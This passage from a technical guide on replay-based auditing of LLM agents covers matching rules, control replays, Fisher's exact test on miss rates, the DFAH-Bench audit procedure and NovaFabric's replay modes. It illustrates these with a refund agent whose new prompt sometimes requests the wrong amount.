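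2. Which part of the matching key differs? The auditor should read both calls and decide whether the difference could affect the response. In case DQ-003, Khatchadourian reports that one run searched the earlier fixes with a pattern ending in "corporate_actions" and found nothing. The other two runs used a pattern ending in "lookup" and found an entry about 50 earlier cases. The patterns look like two names for one problem, but they returned different evidence. All three runs still escalated the case.

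3. Does the miss recur in control replays? ZenML recommends an unchanged run before any fork, but an agent that varies needs several. A miss in every control points to the recording, the matching rule or a changed condition such as the date. A miss in only some of them suggests sampling.

4. Does the rate rise after the change? The auditor replays the changed agent under the same conditions and compares the rates.

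A mistake in the early checks makes the later ones unreliable. If the recorder lost the order lookup, a strict system could report 20 misses in 20 replays for both versions, and the prompt would seem to have no effect.

If the second check leads the auditor to loosen the matching rule, they must rerun all the replays, including the controls. Whoever judges which differences matter should not know which replays used the new prompt, so that expectations about the prompt don't influence the judgment.

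For the third check, an auditor using Bernstein can quickly sort the control replays by their final hashes. According to Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, the last hash in a run's journal identifies the whole run, so two identical runs end in the same hash. If 20 controls end in 20 different hashes, they all differed somewhere, though perhaps only in a few words of output. Users can limit how many past journals Bernstein keeps, and it deletes the oldest ones beyond that limit. With a limit of 10, a series of 40 replays would delete most of its own controls, so the auditor should raise the limit or copy the journals first.

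### Six misses in 20 against 15 in 20

Suppose an auditor has passed the first two checks and replays one recording 20 times with the old prompt and 20 times with the new one:

| | Miss | No miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| New prompt | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the prompt has no effect. There are 21 misses in the 40 replays. Without an effect, they are equally likely to fall on any of the 40, so the probability that exactly k of them fall on the old prompt is

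P(k) = C(21, k) × C(19, 20 − k) / C(40, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 6, this is 0.0046. Adding the probabilities for 5 down to 1 gives 0.0052. The equally uneven splits in the other direction, with 15 or more misses on the old prompt, have the same total probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.01.

Such a split would be unusual if the prompt had no effect. The probability that the prompt had no effect also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand, so the p-value alone doesn't give it. The observed miss rate rose by 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%, but this estimate is imprecise because each group had only 20 replays. The 95% interval for the difference, by Newcombe's method, runs from about 14 to 66 points.

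Smaller experiments can easily be inconclusive. With 3 misses in 10 against 8 in 10, the p-value is 0.07, even though the difference is slightly larger. A high miss rate in the controls can also make the result inconclusive. If 16 of 20 controls miss, the p-value is 0.11 even when all 20 replays of the changed agent miss. The auditor can then run more replays or improve the matching rule to remove false misses, which is often better.

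The calculation assumes that the replays are independent and that the two groups differ only in the prompt. If all the controls run in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, the groups may also differ in the load on the provider's servers. Alternating between the prompts reduces this problem. The date, the matching rule and the handling of unmatched calls must also be the same in both groups. Each replay counts once, however often the agent retries a call.

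The auditor must also set the number of replays in advance. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every replay and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. A sequential test allows repeated checks because its stopping rule accounts for them. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, NovaFabric's command for comparing runs includes one, the sequential probability ratio test.

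Forty replays of one recording cover only one case, so they don't show how the new prompt affects other customers. An auditor who tests 100 recordings separately at the 5% level should expect up to five false alarms if the prompt has no effect.

A higher miss rate also doesn't mean the agent has become worse, since all 15 misses could be harmless rewordings. The auditor should count wrong refunds separately. If none of the 20 control replays requests a wrong amount and 5 of the 20 other replays do, the two-sided p-value is 0.047. The auditor can only count wrong refunds if the replays reach the refund, so the matching rule must let reworded searches through.

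### DFAH-Bench's five-step procedure

Khatchadourian proposes a procedure for auditing repeated runs, based on the results of DFAH-Bench. He has not tested whether it helps auditors or how much time the reviews would take. These are its steps:

1. Record what stays the same between the runs: the versions of the case and its data, the model and provider, the sampling settings and the tools. Decide which observations every run must include, and whether a run may use no tools at all.
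2. Account for every planned run, including those that failed and those for which the software filled in a default decision. Compare the recorder's list of calls with the log of completed calls before calculating any agreement, and leave a case unresolved if the two can't be reconciled.
3. Look at the fields that changed in each case, as well as the averages. Count the cases in which all runs reached the same decision by different paths, and report separately what share of all cases needs review.
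4. Apply the rules of the task to each difference and classify it as harmless, a possible failure of a control, or unresolved. Someone who understands the task has to make this judgment, because a different path alone doesn't show which class applies.
5. Follow each action through to its outcome. Record separately whether the system permitted the action, whether the action ran, whether the task succeeded and what it cost. Include cases in which no decision was available, exhausted retries and the time that reviewers spent.

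The two Qwen scores that include DQ-011 show why the third step goes beyond averages. The model completed 100 cases eight times each, and its average agreement was 99.625% both for decisions and for the order of tool names (the path). In DQ-011, all eight decisions agreed but one path differed, and in DQ-040, all eight paths agreed but one decision differed. These exceptions cancel out when the two averages are compared, so the equal scores don't show that stable decisions always came with stable paths.

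Khatchadourian's simulated bank, described in the section on Docker's recorder, gives a reason for including unavailable decisions in the fifth step. In the main study, 98.2% of the 656 answers the generative judge returned were in a valid format. But 916 proposed changes needed a decision, and 259 of them never reached the model because the input was too large. Only 70.3% of the 916 received a valid decision. Leaving out stopped replays distorts a comparison in the same way, as described for Kitaru.

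The second step serves the same purpose as the check for lost calls, and the third and fourth cover how to interpret individual differences. But the procedure is for repeated runs of one version of an agent. To find the effect of a change, an auditor has to run the procedure on both versions and compare the results.

### NovaFabric's five replay modes

NovaFabric defines each replay mode by a guarantee. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the guarantees in the October 2026 version are:

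| Mode | Runs the agent's program? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| `forensic` | No | Read-only inspection of any recording |
| `semantic` | No | A score for how similar recorded responses are as text |
| `exact` | No | A report on whether the run meets the conditions for an exact rerun |
| `mocked` | Yes | The recorded command runs with recorded model responses and MCP results |
| `intervention` (experimental) | Yes | The same, after the user replaces a recorded model or tool event |

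The names `exact` and `semantic` can mislead. `exact` checks for a fixed software environment and a random seed on every model call, but it doesn't rerun anything. `semantic` uses the text similarity score from Python's standard library, described in the section on VCR.py, which doesn't compare meanings. "I have refunded 40." and "I have refunded 400." score 0.97.

The guarantees have also changed while the names stayed the same. In his September 2026 paper, Seyedkazemi Ardebili described `exact` as a rerun with the same model weights and `semantic` as a rerun with a model that might differ, followed by a comparison of meanings. An audit that reports a "semantic replay" without the software version could be referring to the old guarantee or the new one.

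When `mocked` mode stops at a miss or an unused response, it writes a record of the divergence. The command normally returns exit code 1, but if the agent's own program fails with another code, NovaFabric returns that code instead. A script that checks only for exit code 1 could overlook a miss, so it should read the divergence record. Exit code 2 means nothing ran, for example because a file was unusable.

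With the option `--permissive`, NovaFabric logs a warning on each divergence and continues. If it intercepts a tool call that it can't serve, it runs the call live only if the user has allowed that class of call, such as read-only calls or calls with outside effects. NovaFabric puts all MCP calls in the class "unknown", so an unrecorded refund over MCP would run live only if the user had also set `--allow-unknown-mutation`. Model calls are less well protected: if the agent uses a feature of the provider's library that NovaFabric can't replay, `--permissive` sends the request to the real provider.

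These permissions apply only to calls that NovaFabric intercepts. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says in the documentation for version 0.109.0, from November 2026, that `mocked` mode serves recorded MCP results and runs other tools live. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. A refund tool written as an ordinary Python function could therefore pay the customer again without causing a miss. An experimental feature can replay such a function if the developer has declared it to the recorder.

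The September version of `mocked` mode replaced only model responses. In tests with ten workloads that used tools, no replay contacted a live model, but only two finished. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the eight failures to the missing tool responses. The October version can serve recorded tool results, but he has not repeated the experiment with it.

Like any full replay, `mocked` mode can't show that the model would choose a refund of 400. `intervention` mode can't show how the agent would respond to an edit. If the auditor changes the recorded order lookup to show a payment of 400, NovaFabric writes the edit into the output recording but doesn't pass it to the running agent.

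Seyedkazemi Ardebili recommends checking whether an agent behaves differently by recording a new run and comparing it with the old one. The new run is live, so a payment tool needs a test account. NovaFabric first pairs tool calls that have the same name and arguments, then pairs the remaining calls to each tool by position. The refunds of 40 and 400 would appear as one changed call, even if the agent had also reworded its search.

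### What an audit report should state

A report should describe the matching rule precisely enough for another person to apply it. The description should include the fields the system compared, the fields it ignored or normalized, whether it could reuse a response, and the software version. If the auditor loosened the rule after reading the misses, they should disclose this in the report and give the results under both rules.

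The report should list every unmatched call and what the agent received in return, because a refused call, a live response and an invented error support different conclusions. The number of misses alone doesn't show which of these occurred. The report should also identify any tools that the replay system didn't intercept.

The section on control replays should give their number and dates, how many had a miss, how many stopped early, and any condition that differed from the original run. It should also explain how the auditor checked the recording for lost calls. An invented statement for the refund example could read:

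> We replayed one run of 30 June. We found no tool calls in the payment service's log or the recorded model requests that were missing from the recording. The replay system required the same tool and arguments, except that it accepted any wording in a policy search, and it used each response at most once. It refused any unmatched call and ended the replay. A firewall allowed connections only to the model provider, and the agent received no live tool data or invented errors. On 29 August we ran 20 replays with the old prompt and 20 with the new one, alternating between them, and gave the agent the date of the original run. We chose these numbers and the rule beforehand. Five replays with the new prompt requested a refund of 400, while none with the old prompt requested a refund other than 40 (two-sided Fisher test, p = 0.047). Two other replays with the new prompt stopped at an unrecorded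 search of old customer conversations. We counted them as replays without a wrong refund, although they might have requested one later. In one replay with the old prompt, the agent skipped the policy search, which left a response unused but caused no miss. With the new prompt, the agent can request 400 after reading an order for 40 and the correct policy. We have moderate evidence, from a single order, that the new prompt makes this more likely.
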